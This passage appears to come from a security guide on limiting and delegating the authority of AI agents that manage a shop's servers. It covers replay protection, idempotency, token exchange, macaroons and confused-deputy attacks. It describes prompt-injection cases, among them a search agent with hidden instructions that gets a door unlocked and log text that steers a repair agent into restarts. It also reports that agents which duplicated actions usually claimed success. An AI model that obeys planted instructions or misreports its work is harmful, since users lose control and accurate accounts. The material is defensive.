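### After a restart or with a wrong clock

The built-in list in agentmesh exists only in memory, so restarting the program empties it. On the busy host, an attacker could then repeat any command that still passed the time check. For example, if a command reboots the machine and the reboot takes 20 seconds, a copy delivered right afterwards could reboot it again.

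Neuman's standard requires a server that has lost its list to reject all requests until the old ones can no longer pass the time check. The busy host would have to wait 60 seconds, because it might have accepted a command dated 30 seconds ahead just before it went down. A host can instead keep the list on disk. The documentation for MIT's *replay cache*, part of a common version of Kerberos, warns that writing to disk can slow down heavily loaded servers. The cache can be turned off, but the software then treats every authenticator as new. Web-17 handles only a few commands a week, so it can write each nonce to disk before acting without slowing down noticeably.

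If web-17's clock is ten minutes slow, it refuses genuine commands because they seem to come from the future, and it accepts commands that should have expired. A clock that moves backwards is more dangerous. Suppose web-17 runs a restart command at 02:10 and deletes its nonce once the command expires. If an attacker who controls the company's time source later sets the clock back to 02:10, the old command will pass every check. To prevent this, web-17 can record on disk the latest expiry time for which it has deleted nonces, and refuse any command with that expiry time or an earlier one, whatever the clock shows.

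The sender's clock can also be wrong. Microsoft's gateway specification rejects messages that are too old but includes no check for messages dated in the future. If a sender's clock ran a day fast, its messages would pass the age check for more than a day, long after the receiver had deleted their nonces. The agentmesh code rejects messages dated too far in the past or the future.

The shop's commands expire five minutes after the signing service issues them, and web-17 stores each nonce until then. A longer period would let the relay hold commands for hosts that are offline, but would also give an attacker more time to use a command the host had never received.

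### One command on forty hosts

Each host keeps its own list of nonces, so if the relay sent all 40 servers a restart command that named no recipient, each server would treat the nonce as new and restart. Each server's log would show one ordinary command, so an investigator would have to compare the logs to notice that the nonces matched. Neither of Microsoft's two message formats has a signed field for the recipient, so developers who use them have to put the recipient in the message itself.

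A shared list of nonces would stop 39 of the 40 restarts. The gateway specification supports such a list, and Neuman requires servers that use the same Kerberos name to share their replay cache if the application has no other protection. But a shared list doesn't control which host runs the command. MIT describes an attacker who blocks a message from its intended service and then uses it once on another service on the same host. The shop's relay could withhold a restart from web-17 and deliver it to web-18. The list must also be available whenever a command arrives, so an outage would stop patching on every host. If the signed message names web-17, web-18 can reject it without consulting another machine.

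### Counters and challenges

Sender and receiver can also number their messages. IPsec, which protects traffic between computers or networks, works this way. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005; RFC 4303) specifies its encryption protocol, in which the sender numbers packets from 1 upwards. Networks often deliver packets out of order, so the receiver uses a sliding window, normally of 64 numbers, rather than requiring each number to be higher than the last.

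If the highest number so far is 100, the window runs from 37 to 100. The receiver treats a new packet as follows:

- It accepts packet 90 if that number has not arrived before, and rejects it otherwise.
- It rejects packet 30 even if it has never seen it, because the number is below the window.
- It accepts packet 105 and moves the window up to cover 42 to 105.

The receiver moves the window only after checking that the packet is genuine. Otherwise a forged packet with a huge sequence number would push the window so far ahead that the receiver would reject all the genuine ones.

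A counter needs no clock and very little storage. The signing service could keep one number for each of the 40 hosts, and each host would store the last number it accepted. But both ends have to preserve these numbers. If an administrator restores the signing service from an old backup, its counter falls behind and web-17 rejects genuine commands. Restoring web-17 from an old snapshot makes it accept old commands again. A second signing service would also need its own set of counters, since Kent specifies no replay protection for several senders on one connection.

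In challenge-response, the host sends the sender a random value and accepts only a command whose signature covers that value. This works even if a clock is wrong. If the host restarts, it forgets the open challenge and refuses the command, so it fails closed. But challenge-response requires an extra exchange of messages while both sides are online, so the relay can't store commands for later.

*SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol that lets someone approve one use of a stored secret without revealing the secret to the agent. The service that holds the secret issues a random value as a challenge, and the approver signs it together with a hash of the exact operation. The service deletes the value when an answer arrives, even if the answer then fails another check. Unanswered challenges expire within minutes.

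| Method | What the receiver stores | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp alone | Nothing | Copies pass until the tolerance runs out |
| Timestamp and nonce | Recent nonces | Copies can pass if the host loses the list or its clock goes back |
| Counter | The highest number and a small window | Copies can pass after someone restores an old snapshot |
| Challenge-response | Open challenges | The host can't receive commands prepared while it was offline |

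### When the agent asks again

All four methods detect copies of an old message, so they miss a new message that contains the same instruction. Suppose an engineer approves one restart of web-17. The host restarts the service, but the connection drops before the reply reaches the agent, and the agent's request times out. The agent requests the restart again, and the signing service signs a second command with a new time and nonce, which passes every freshness check. The helper's ten-minute limit on restarts would stop a quick retry but not a later one.

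*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term semantic replay for carrying out one authorization more times than was allowed, with new message or token identifiers. In the paper's example, a user confirms one $500 transfer, and the system issues a single-use token for it. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent makes an equivalent request, receives a new token and sends another $500, although it has used each token only once.

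Rejecting old tokens can't prevent this, because the second token is new and won't be on the list of used tokens. The issuer would need a lasting record that the user approved one transfer and that the first token used up that approval. The shop has such a record for installations but not for restarts. Both installation commands would include approval A-3107, which the helper accepts only once.

An honest agent on an unreliable network can cause semantic replay without any attacker. A hostile relay can also provoke it by withholding replies.

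### How often agents repeat an action

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as charging customers or deploying software, and made services fail at chosen moments. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. A record of what each service had actually done showed whether an action happened twice.

When a service completed a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They usually checked what had happened before trying again. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because their check found nothing and the original request took effect later. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%. The shop's nonce check would block a request delivered twice, but not a second request that an agent sends while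 the first is delayed.

Li proves that better checking can't fully solve the problem of delayed requests. After a timeout, the first request may be lost or only delayed, and every check gives the same result in both cases until the delayed request arrives. An agent that eventually retries, as it must if the request was lost, will also retry when the request is only delayed, and the action will happen twice.

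The proof no longer applies if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. Signed commands with an expiry time give the shop a known limit. Web-17 won't start a command after its five minutes are up, so the agent can wait until then, allow time for a restart to finish, and check the host before it asks again.

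Automatic retries by the harness make the problem worse because they hide the first failure from the model. In Li's tests, they reduced the share of runs with exactly one execution from 72% to 50%. A safeguard described as checking before it retried also backfired with one strong model, GPT-6 Sol, which asked a human operator for help less often. Its duplicate rate in the delayed cases rose from 50% to 71%.

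Staff are unlikely to learn about a duplicate from the agent. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Idempotency keys

A service can make retries safe by accepting an idempotency key, a unique value that the client sends with a request and repeats if it retries. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, describe how a web service should respond:

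- If the key is new, it processes the request.
- If it has already completed a request with that key, it returns a reply consistent with that result and doesn't repeat the action.
- If the first request is still running, it reports a conflict.
- If the key arrives with different contents, it refuses the request.

A server refuses a request that repeats a nonce, but it answers one that repeats an idempotency key with the earlier result. An agent that lost a reply needs that result, because a refusal wouldn't show whether the restart had worked. For unreliable networks, Kerberos similarly allows a server to recognise a duplicate request and resend its first reply.

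In Li's tests, only two of the eleven operations that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. When Li changed the services so that all eleven did, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs without further help. In the delayed cases, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Duplicates did result from 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and from both retries for which the agent had invented a new key.

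The key therefore has to stay the same, and a language model can't be relied on to preserve it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that return to an earlier saved state after a crash. A conventional program would send the same request again, but a model writes a new one, often with a new identifier. The service carried out the action twice in all 10 trials with a restored agent, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

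The harness can compute the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) derives it from a hash of the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. But the time of a second request doesn't show whether it is a retry or a new decision. With ten-minute blocks, an attempt at 02:09:58 and a retry at 02:10:03 would get different keys, while two restarts that the staff deliberately ordered at 02:11 and 02:18 would share one.

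### How CapLease counts uses

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, ties the key to the user's decision. If an engineer approves one restart of web-17, it works like this:

1. A separate check decides whether the agent may request this restart at all.
2. CapLease computes an action identity, σ = (P, h_c, h_a, R). P is the user, h_c and h_a are hashes of the operation and its arguments, and R is the target, web-17.
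3. It adds the confirmation event e, which records that the engineer approved this action, and the budget b, the number of times it may happen. Here b = 1. The authorization is the combination α = (σ, e, b).
4. A ledger, meaning a database that survives crashes, creates a record in the state "issued". It allows only one record for each pair of σ and e, so an agent that asks again gets the existing record and no extra budget.
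5. Before the command runs, the ledger changes the state from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step. If several workers try at once, only one succeeds.
6. The same step creates the idempotency key k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), a hash of the record's identifier ν, the number j of this use within the budget, and the name of the tool.
7. The executor, the program that carries out the action, sends the command with k. The target returns a receipt containing k, and the ledger changes the state to "committed".

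The ledger needs e to distinguish a retry from a second restart that the engineer approves next week, and σ to prevent an agent from using the approval of a restart for some other action.

Before hashing a request, CapLease converts it to a standard form, and it rejects any request whose meaning is ambiguous.

The "prepared" state allows recovery after a crash. The shop's helper marks an approval as used before it starts the installer, so a crash between the two steps uses up the approval without installing anything. In CapLease, the record stays "prepared" after such a crash, and the recovery process sends the command again with the same key. The target returns the old result if the first attempt succeeded, or runs the command if it never started.

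Xu and colleagues summarise the guarantee as N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b. The number of effects can't exceed the number of uses admitted for execution, which can't exceed the number issued, which can't exceed the budget. The ledger alone enforces the limits on issued and admitted uses, but the limit on effects also depends on the target.

### What the tests found

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request after an uncertain outcome. They tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 recorded runs. The agents made an equivalent request again in 4,036 of them (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart.

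These figures count requests, not completed actions, so they don't conflict with the 0.5% that Li found for strong models after a lost reply. They show how often the control behind the agent has to recognise a repeated request. A system that tracked only token identifiers rejected every reused token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests.

Xu and colleagues then compared several controls on 282 workflows. Progent enforces programmable privilege rules, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority just before an action. The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of failure got through:

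| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | Fresh token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| *SUDP* | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
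| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scores of 100% for Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are little indication of their quality, because they are designed to decide whether an action is allowed, not how often. SUDP requires a new signature from the approver for every grant, and its result depends on the test's assumption that one confirmation can produce a second grant. That is realistic if software signs automatically. A person would see a second request and could refuse it, but might well approve it if the agent reported that the first attempt had timed out.

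The last row of the table, the server ledger, is the most useful for the shop. It keeps the same records as CapLease and applies the same steps, but CapLease gives the executor a signed description of the authorization, while the server ledger gives it only a reference to the record and the executor asks the server to check each use. Both designs blocked every failure in the table and had no failures in tests with eight simultaneous users of one approval, repeated confirmations and 28,200 races between withdrawing an approval and using it. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record, and the shop could get it by adding a table of approvals to its signing service, without a new kind of token.

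In 12,000 crash schedules, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes at twelve different points. No used approval became valid again, and no action happened twice as long as the target honoured the key. In another 7,896 tests, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, CapLease never exceeded a budget. Legitimate users could always spend the full amount, so CapLease wasn't safe just because it refused everything. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

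The agent also needs to know why the system refused it. Of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal included a structured reason, and 55 when they also replanned around that reason.

### What CapLease assumes

The results hold only if the ledger's inputs are correct. In a test with 324 pairs of requests that did the same thing but were worded differently, the standard forms reduced the share that went undetected from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 pairs to 3. Each remaining pair could let an agent repeat an action. Incorrect tool descriptions are far more harmful. When Xu and colleagues marked tools that make changes as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

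Each confirmation needs a stable identifier. Otherwise, if the approval screen reloads and records the engineer's single click as two events, the ledger will work as designed and allow two restarts.

The ledger must also never go back to an earlier state. If an administrator restores it from last night's backup, every approval used since then becomes valid again. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that a single-use token in Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing secrets, reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. After a restore, the shop should cancel all open approvals and ask the staff to renew the ones they still need.

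Above all, the target has to honour the key. CapLease records the admission before it sends the command, but it can't update its ledger and restart a service on another machine in one indivisible step. If the reply gets lost and the target ignores the key, the retry repeats the action. When Xu and colleagues tested a target that ignored keys, crashes after the action but before the receipt caused duplicates.

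On its own hosts, the company can build this support into the privileged helper, which would store each key with its result. The service could still be restarted twice if the helper crashes after restarting it but before storing the result. The company can prevent this by making the operation itself idempotent. Instead of "restart the service", the command could be "make sure the service has started since 02:10". The helper would check when the running process began and do nothing if that was after 02:10.

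The company has less control over outside services such as the load balancer. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't rely on an idempotency key unless the server is already known to respect it. Some requests are harmless to repeat, such as telling the load balancer to send no traffic to web-17. For the others, the harness should stop after an unclear result and ask a person. In Li's tests, strong models did this in 87% of failed cases when a service gave them no way to check the result. They caused fewer duplicates with those services (13%) than with services that let them check (28% to 31%).

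## Passing limited authority to other agents and tools

So far a single agent has done all the work on the 40 servers. Companies often split larger jobs among several agents, for instance one that plans, one that reads logs and one that makes repairs. The planner then has to give the others some of its permissions. If it hands over its token, every helper can do whatever the planner can, and an attacker gains as much from hijacking a helper as from hijacking the planner.

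### Delegation, impersonation and narrowing

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) distinguishes two ways of using someone else's rights. In delegation, an agent acts for an engineer but keeps its own identity, so the service receiving a request can identify both. In impersonation, the service can't tell the agent from the engineer, as when an agent uses a person's login.

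Narrowing means passing on authority that is smaller than one's own and that the receiver can't widen. Suppose the shop's checkout starts failing at 02:00. The engineer on duty authorizes a coordinating agent to deal with the fault on ten hosts. At 02:10 the coordinating agent gives a repair agent permission to restart the shop's service on three of them for ten minutes:

| | Operations | Hosts | Until |
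|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own rights | Read logs, restart, install | web-01 to web-40 | 06:00 |
| Her grant to the coordinating agent | Read logs, restart | web-01 to web-10 | 03:00 |
| Its grant to the repair agent | Restart | web-05 to web-07 | 02:20 |

The rule for an agent working for one person also applies to the whole chain. If E, C and R are the sets of actions in the three rows, the repair agent is permitted only the actions that appear in all three, P = E ∩ C ∩ R. Any limits on the repair agent's own identity narrow this set further.

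Here the intersection equals the last row, but it matters when a grant is too wide. Suppose a planted instruction makes the coordinating agent grant installations and restarts on web-05 to web-40 until 06:00. The repair agent still gets only restarts on web-05 to web-10 until 03:00, because the coordinating agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have.

The intersection doesn't limit how often the repair agent can restart web-05 in its ten minutes. Enforcing such a limit requires a ledger like the one described earlier, with both agents drawing on the same budget.

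### Asking a central service for a narrower token

In token exchange, an authorization server, the service that issues a company's tokens, replaces one token with another. For the repair agent, it could work like this:

1. The coordinating agent sends the server its own token, a token that identifies the repair agent, and the scope it wants to pass on.
2. The server authenticates the coordinating agent and validates both tokens. A field called `may_act` in the first token can name who is allowed to act for the engineer.
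3. The server checks that the requested scope lies within the old one and issues a new token.
4. The coordinating agent gives the new token to the repair agent, which presents it to the shop's signing service with each restart request. The signing service checks the token before it signs a command.

The repair agent never holds the broader token. The new one could contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
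  "aud": "https://signer.shop.example",
  "sub": "engineer@shop.example",
  "scope": "restart:web-05 restart:web-06 restart:web-07",
  "exp": 1796437200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "repair-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinating-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `aud` field names the service that should accept the token, and `sub` names the person whose rights are in use. The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the nested `act` field names the earlier one. If the request in step 1 had left out the repair agent's token, the result could only have been impersonation.

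The check in step 3 is the shop's own rule. Jones and colleagues allow the server to issue a narrower token but don't require it to, so a company has to configure its server to refuse wider ones. A request for several hosts can also be broader than it looks, because the standard applies every listed scope to every listed service. If the coordinating agent asked for `restart` and `read-log` at web-05 and web-06, the token would cover both operations on both hosts, even if the job required only a restart of one and the log of the other. Putting the host's name in the scope, as above, avoids this.

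The record of earlier actors is also less useful than it looks. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors across several token exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Two companies can therefore both follow RFC 8693 and still be unable to interpret each other's chains.

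A central service that can issue any token is a valuable target for attackers. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman promotes his own draft standard, which splits the service in two. One part decides on requests without access to credentials, and the other issues credentials only when it receives a signed decision. In his example, an agent gets a token that can only read performance figures and expires after 60 seconds. Hartman argues that a hijacked agent couldn't move on to the database because it doesn't yet have a database credential. But the agent can request one, and his design approves low-risk requests automatically, so the protection depends on the approval policy at least as much as on the token's short lifetime.

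### Adding restrictions without asking

A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues built it from a chain of HMACs, each of which is the key for the next.

To authorize the coordinating agent, the signing service picks a secret root key K and computes:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant-81")
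s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation is read-log or restart")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "host is web-01 to web-10")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time is before 03:00")
```

The coordinating agent receives the identifier `grant-81`, the three caveats and the last code, s3. It doesn't receive K or the earlier codes. To narrow the macaroon for the repair agent, it continues the chain:

```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "operation is restart")
s5 = HMAC(s4, "host is web-05 to web-07")
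s6 = HMAC(s5, "time is before 02:20")
```

It then passes on the identifier, all six caveats and s6, and keeps s3 to itself. When the repair agent requests a restart, the signing service recomputes the whole chain from K, compares the result with s6, and then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

To remove the last caveat, the repair agent would need s5, which nobody can compute from s6. It can add a caveat such as "host is web-01 to web-40", but this changes nothing because the other caveats still apply. The construction therefore produces the intersection automatically, whereas a token exchange server has to compute it correctly each time.

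A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as confirmation from the shop's incident system that the incident is still open. To require this, the engineer adds a caveat with a fresh key, encrypted once for the incident system and once for the signing service. The repair agent asks the incident system for a statement, which the system authenticates with that key and can set to expire in a minute or less. Once the engineer closes the incident, the agents can't get new statements, and their permission ends when the last one expires.

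As with any HMAC, anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one, so only the signing service should hold K. Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key version that avoids this problem. It's slower, but the difference doesn't matter for a few restarts a night. On their test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while generating a new RSA key pair, which each step of the public-key version needs, took 54 milliseconds.

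Caveats restrict only what their writers anticipated, so if the signing service later gained a `wipe-disk` operation, an old macaroon that restricted only hosts and times would permit it. Birgisson and colleagues recommend refusing new operations to old macaroons by default. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, and says the library that most people treat as the standard is quirky. He also describes using a macaroon as an OAuth token, so that the central service issues it and the holder can narrow its scope or make it expire sooner.

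### Revocation, offline use and theft

| | Token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing while the issuer is offline | Impossible | Possible |
| Using a token while the issuer is offline | Possible if the receiver can check its signature | Impossible unless another service has the root key |
| Cancelling the engineer's original grant | Tokens already issued from it may keep working | Deleting its root key stops every macaroon derived from it |
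| Cancelling only the repair agent's permission | Revoke its token, if receivers check for revocation | Use a list of cancelled macaroons, or a caveat that requires fresh proof |
| What a thief can do | Use the token until it expires, and possibly exchange it for others | Use it within its caveats |
| Record of who passed it on | Earlier actors, if the server includes them | None that the codes can prove |

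Revocation differs between exchanged tokens and macaroons. An exchanged token is a new object, and Jones and colleagues note that the exchange does not tightly link it to the old one. If the engineer cancels her grant at 02:12, the repair agent's token may work until 02:20 unless the company has built a way to cancel both. The macaroons derived from her grant all depend on one root key, so the service can revoke them together if it keeps a separate key for each grant.

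A server that exchanges tokens should authenticate whoever makes the request, because otherwise a thief can exchange a stolen token for others. To make theft less useful, a company can use DPoP to tie an OAuth token to a key, and the holder of a macaroon can add a caveat that limits its use to one network address before passing it on.

The last row of the table matters after an incident. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat with any name in it, so the codes show that the authority came from `grant-81` but not which agents handled it.

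### The confused deputy

Narrow tokens limit what each agent can do with its own authority, but they don't stop one agent from persuading another to use authority that the first lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem, using a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so administrators had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

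Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics under its own authority and debugging output under the user's, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file would have protected only that file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

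His solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. (Linux capabilities, described earlier, are something different.) The user would have to give the compiler a capability to write to the output file, and a user who isn't allowed to write to the billing records has no such capability for them to give.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) demonstrates the same problem with agents. A user installs a third-party web search agent on a system that already has an agent for the door locks. The search agent has hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. It can't operate the lock, but it broadcasts "Help me unlock the front door" to the other agents, and the lock agent unlocks it. A web page with a planted instruction can make a benign search agent send the same message.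 The attack also worked on two other multi-agent systems, including one whose agents message each other directly.

On the 40 servers, the weak agent could be a log reader with no permission to restart anything. A stranger sends a web request that adds a sentence to the log, and the log reader reports to the repair agent that web-05 to web-07 need a restart. The repair agent has a valid token to restart those three servers.

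### What signatures prove about a request

Signing the messages between agents lets the repair agent verify who is asking, but it does not solve this. Suppose the log reader, which has no restart rights, signs its message and the repair agent verifies it. The repair agent then sends its own token to the signing service, which finds the request within the token's limits and signs a command. Web-05 verifies the command and restarts. The log reader has therefore caused a restart, even though every signature is genuine.

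The signatures proved who sent each message, but the signing service received only the repair agent's request. It could have applied the log reader's limits only if the request had also carried the log reader's identity and permissions. The service would then have refused, because the permissions "read logs" and "restart" have no action in common.

The harness has to attach this information, because a hijacked model could leave it out. Recording the log reader as an earlier actor in an OAuth token isn't enough, because RFC 8693 forbids services to base access decisions on the nested `act` fields. The token's scope must already include the limits of everyone in the chain when the server issues the token.

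However, the agents couldn't do their job if the company applied the intersection to every message. The coordinating agent uses a log reader so that the reader's findings will lead to repairs. The company therefore has to separate requests from reports. A request from the log reader should carry only the log reader's authority. A report from it can inform a repair that the engineer has already authorized, but then the report's reliability matters, and a signature doesn't show whether the report is reliable.

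Capabilities alone don't solve this either. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker has to supply the reference, as at Tymshare, but not every attack in which the attacker only influences what the deputy does. Attacks on agents usually take the second form. The stranger who wrote to the log supplied only text, and the repair agent chose the action from the permissions it already had. Rajani and colleagues also prove, for a small programming language, that tracking the origin of every value, including its influence on the program's choices, prevents all such attacks.

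An agent can make the tool calls its user requested and still cause harm if an attacker controls a single argument. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and another handles untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message replaced the ID, so the agent made exactly the calls the homeowner had asked for but gave the attacker access.

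### Why a tool server should not forward its token

Tools can become confused deputies too. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a tool server offers operations to agents. Suppose the shop has a tool server for the load balancer. The repair agent sends the server a token, and in the simplest design the server passes that token on to the load balancer's API.

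The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids reusing a token across services. An agent must name the target server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. If the server has to call another API, it needs a separate token for that API.

Forwarding a token works only if both services accept it. An intruder on the tool server could then use every token that arrives there to do anything the token permits at the load balancer, skipping the tool server's checks. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the API's logs may attribute the request to the wrong party, and that an agent that can use its token directly at the API can bypass limits such as a cap on requests.

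With a separate token, the tool server acts under its own authority, so it must check what the caller may do before using that authority. Otherwise a caller can misuse it, as happened with Hardy's compiler. *Security Best Practices* describes a case in which a tool server uses a single client identity at an outside service for all its users' applications, and the outside service stores a record of the user's consent in her browser. An attacker registers a new application with the tool server and sends her a link. If she opens it, the outside service recognises the client and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access to her account. To prevent this, the tool server must ask for her consent to each application separately.

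Many servers have a more basic problem with authentication. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 public MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. The researchers who made the measurement also tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### What agent frameworks leave out

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi examine what happens to delegated authority when an attacker fully controls a model's output. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem. They derive eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent. They compare these requirements with three frameworks for building agents, MCP, and existing standards.

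For LangGraph, they ran the framework with a script in place of the model and checked whether it would stop a forbidden tool call. They read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and the text of the MCP specification. The table gives their ratings, with token exchange and macaroons for comparison:

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace authority to a person's grant | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
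| Only narrow at each step | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Tie tokens to their holder | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Pass on revocations | No | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Keep a full audit trail | No | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Decide outside the model | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Two tables in the paper give different ratings for the three items marked "unclear." Both show that MCP does not narrow authority from one agent to the next, which is the main gap for the chain on the 40 servers. The three frameworks aren't presented as authorization systems, so their blank column means developers have to add all of these controls themselves. An independent audit that Dantuluri and Sundi cite reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

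They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues a narrower token at each step and checks every tool call. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

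These numbers mostly confirm that the program works as designed. The sub-agent without the broker held a token for everything, while the one with the broker held a token only for its task, so the ratio depends on the size of the test environment. Random forgeries have practically no chance against HMAC, so trying 200,000 of them would reveal only a badly broken check. The tests used no live model, and the measured time excludes any network connection between agent and broker. A stolen token worked when the attacker could present the victim's workload identity.

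The broker only partly solves the confused deputy problem. It blocks actions outside an agent's token, even when someone has tricked the agent into attempting them. But if a planted sentence leads the repair agent to restart web-05 at 02:15, the broker allows the restart because the token covers it.

### Rules about where information came from

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, addresses that remaining case by following information instead of tokens. It draws a graph of each task, with a node for every user, agent, tool and document store, and an arrow wherever information passes between them. Each node has fixed labels, such as whether its content is trusted and how sensitive its operations are. Before a tool runs, SEAgent looks for forbidden paths that lead to it. The rules in the tests block:

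- unfiltered content from an outside source that leads to a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity
- unfiltered content from a document store that leads to any operation above low sensitivity
- an unverified agent that causes such an operation, directly or through other agents
- highly sensitive personal data that leads to an email

The rule about unverified agents stops the attack on the door lock. The path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and SEAgent blocks the call even though the lock agent has permission to make it.

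On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none with SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, they succeeded in 7% to 80% of cases without protection, depending on the type of attack, and in none with SEAgent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, also did well against instructions in tool results, but it let through 43% to 55% of attacks when poisoned documents reached its planning component.

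A rate of zero is less surprising than it seems, because the rules forbid the paths these attacks take and people had checked the labels. The effect on legitimate work therefore matters just as much. On a set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of those with one or two tools and 5.1% (two tasks) of those with three or more. Both blocked tasks used Wikipedia, which was labelled as unfiltered, before a sensitive operation. With its memory component on, SEAgent got 68.3% of tool calls right, against 73.0% for the unprotected agent. In tasks with two tools, the figure fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

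Evidence is most limited for systems in which several agents work together. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against confused deputy attacks only in a case study, because no large benchmark existed. They also ran two sets of multi-agent tasks, but with SEAgent's rules turned off, so it is unknown how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation between agents. By default, SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule.

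The shop would soon run into this drawback. Its patching agent reads web-17's log after a restart and then restarts web-18. If administrators correctly label the log as unfiltered outside content, SEAgent blocks the restart of web-18. If they label it as trusted, text that an outsider gets into the log can again trigger a restart. The shop could avoid this choice by having ordinary code read the log and return only "running" or "failed" to the agent. An attacker might still trigger the wrong answer, but could no longer pass their own text to the agent.

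## Limiting the damage when one host or credential is taken over

A company with 40 servers on the internet should expect someone to break into one eventually, perhaps through a flaw in its web software that has nothing to do with the agent. The damage then depends on which other systems the intruder can reach and how quickly the company can revoke the permissions the intruder is using.

### Reach after one compromise

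The reach of a compromise is the set of hosts and operations available to an attacker afterwards, including those available through shared services and stored credentials. Using one host to get into another is lateral movement, which *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) treats as unusual edges in a graph whose nodes are the hosts. An administrator can work out reach by following the edges:

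1. Start with the host or credential that the attacker has.
2. List every credential that the attacker can read or use from there.
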